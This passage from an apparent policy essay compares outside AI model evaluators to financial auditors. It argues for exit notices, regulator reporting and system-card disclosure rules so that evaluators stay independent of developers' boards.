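Boards may share management's wish to release a model quickly, and this weakens the reporting line more in AI than in auditing. False accounts mainly hurt investors, whom directors are there to protect. A dangerous model may hurt people with no connection to the company, as Stein and colleagues stress, and even a director who is fully independent of the chief executive may not represent them. Their interests and shareholders' partly overlap, since a serious accident would also cost shareholders money. Directors elected by Anthropic's trustees may have somewhat more freedom, because the trustees have no financial stake. But an evaluator still needs a way to report concerns that does not depend on the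 board, as Ernst & Young did when it came to doubt Super Micro's audit committee as well as its managers. Exit notices and reports to a regulator provide one, so they are worth having even where the committee looks strong.

The most serious objection is that developers would stop letting evaluators in. Companies subject to Item 304 must have an auditor, but a developer could avoid awkward public notices by having no evaluator. One way to reduce this risk is to apply the notice rules to an evaluator only if the developer cites its work in a system card. A developer that wanted secrecy could have it, but could not use the evaluator's name to reassure customers. Government buyers and insurers could add pressure by favouring models whose evaluators have these rights. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

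Developers' recent behaviour supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic agreed that METR could publish without its approval, so at least one developer will accept the risk of public criticism. OpenAI's first agreements were narrower, and a strict exit rule might have made them narrower still. A law requiring outside evaluation would largely remove the objection, since developers could no longer avoid the notice by refusing access. Until then, every developer could publish a yearly statement naming its evaluators or stating that it has none, though the most reluctant probably would not unless a law or a large customer required it.
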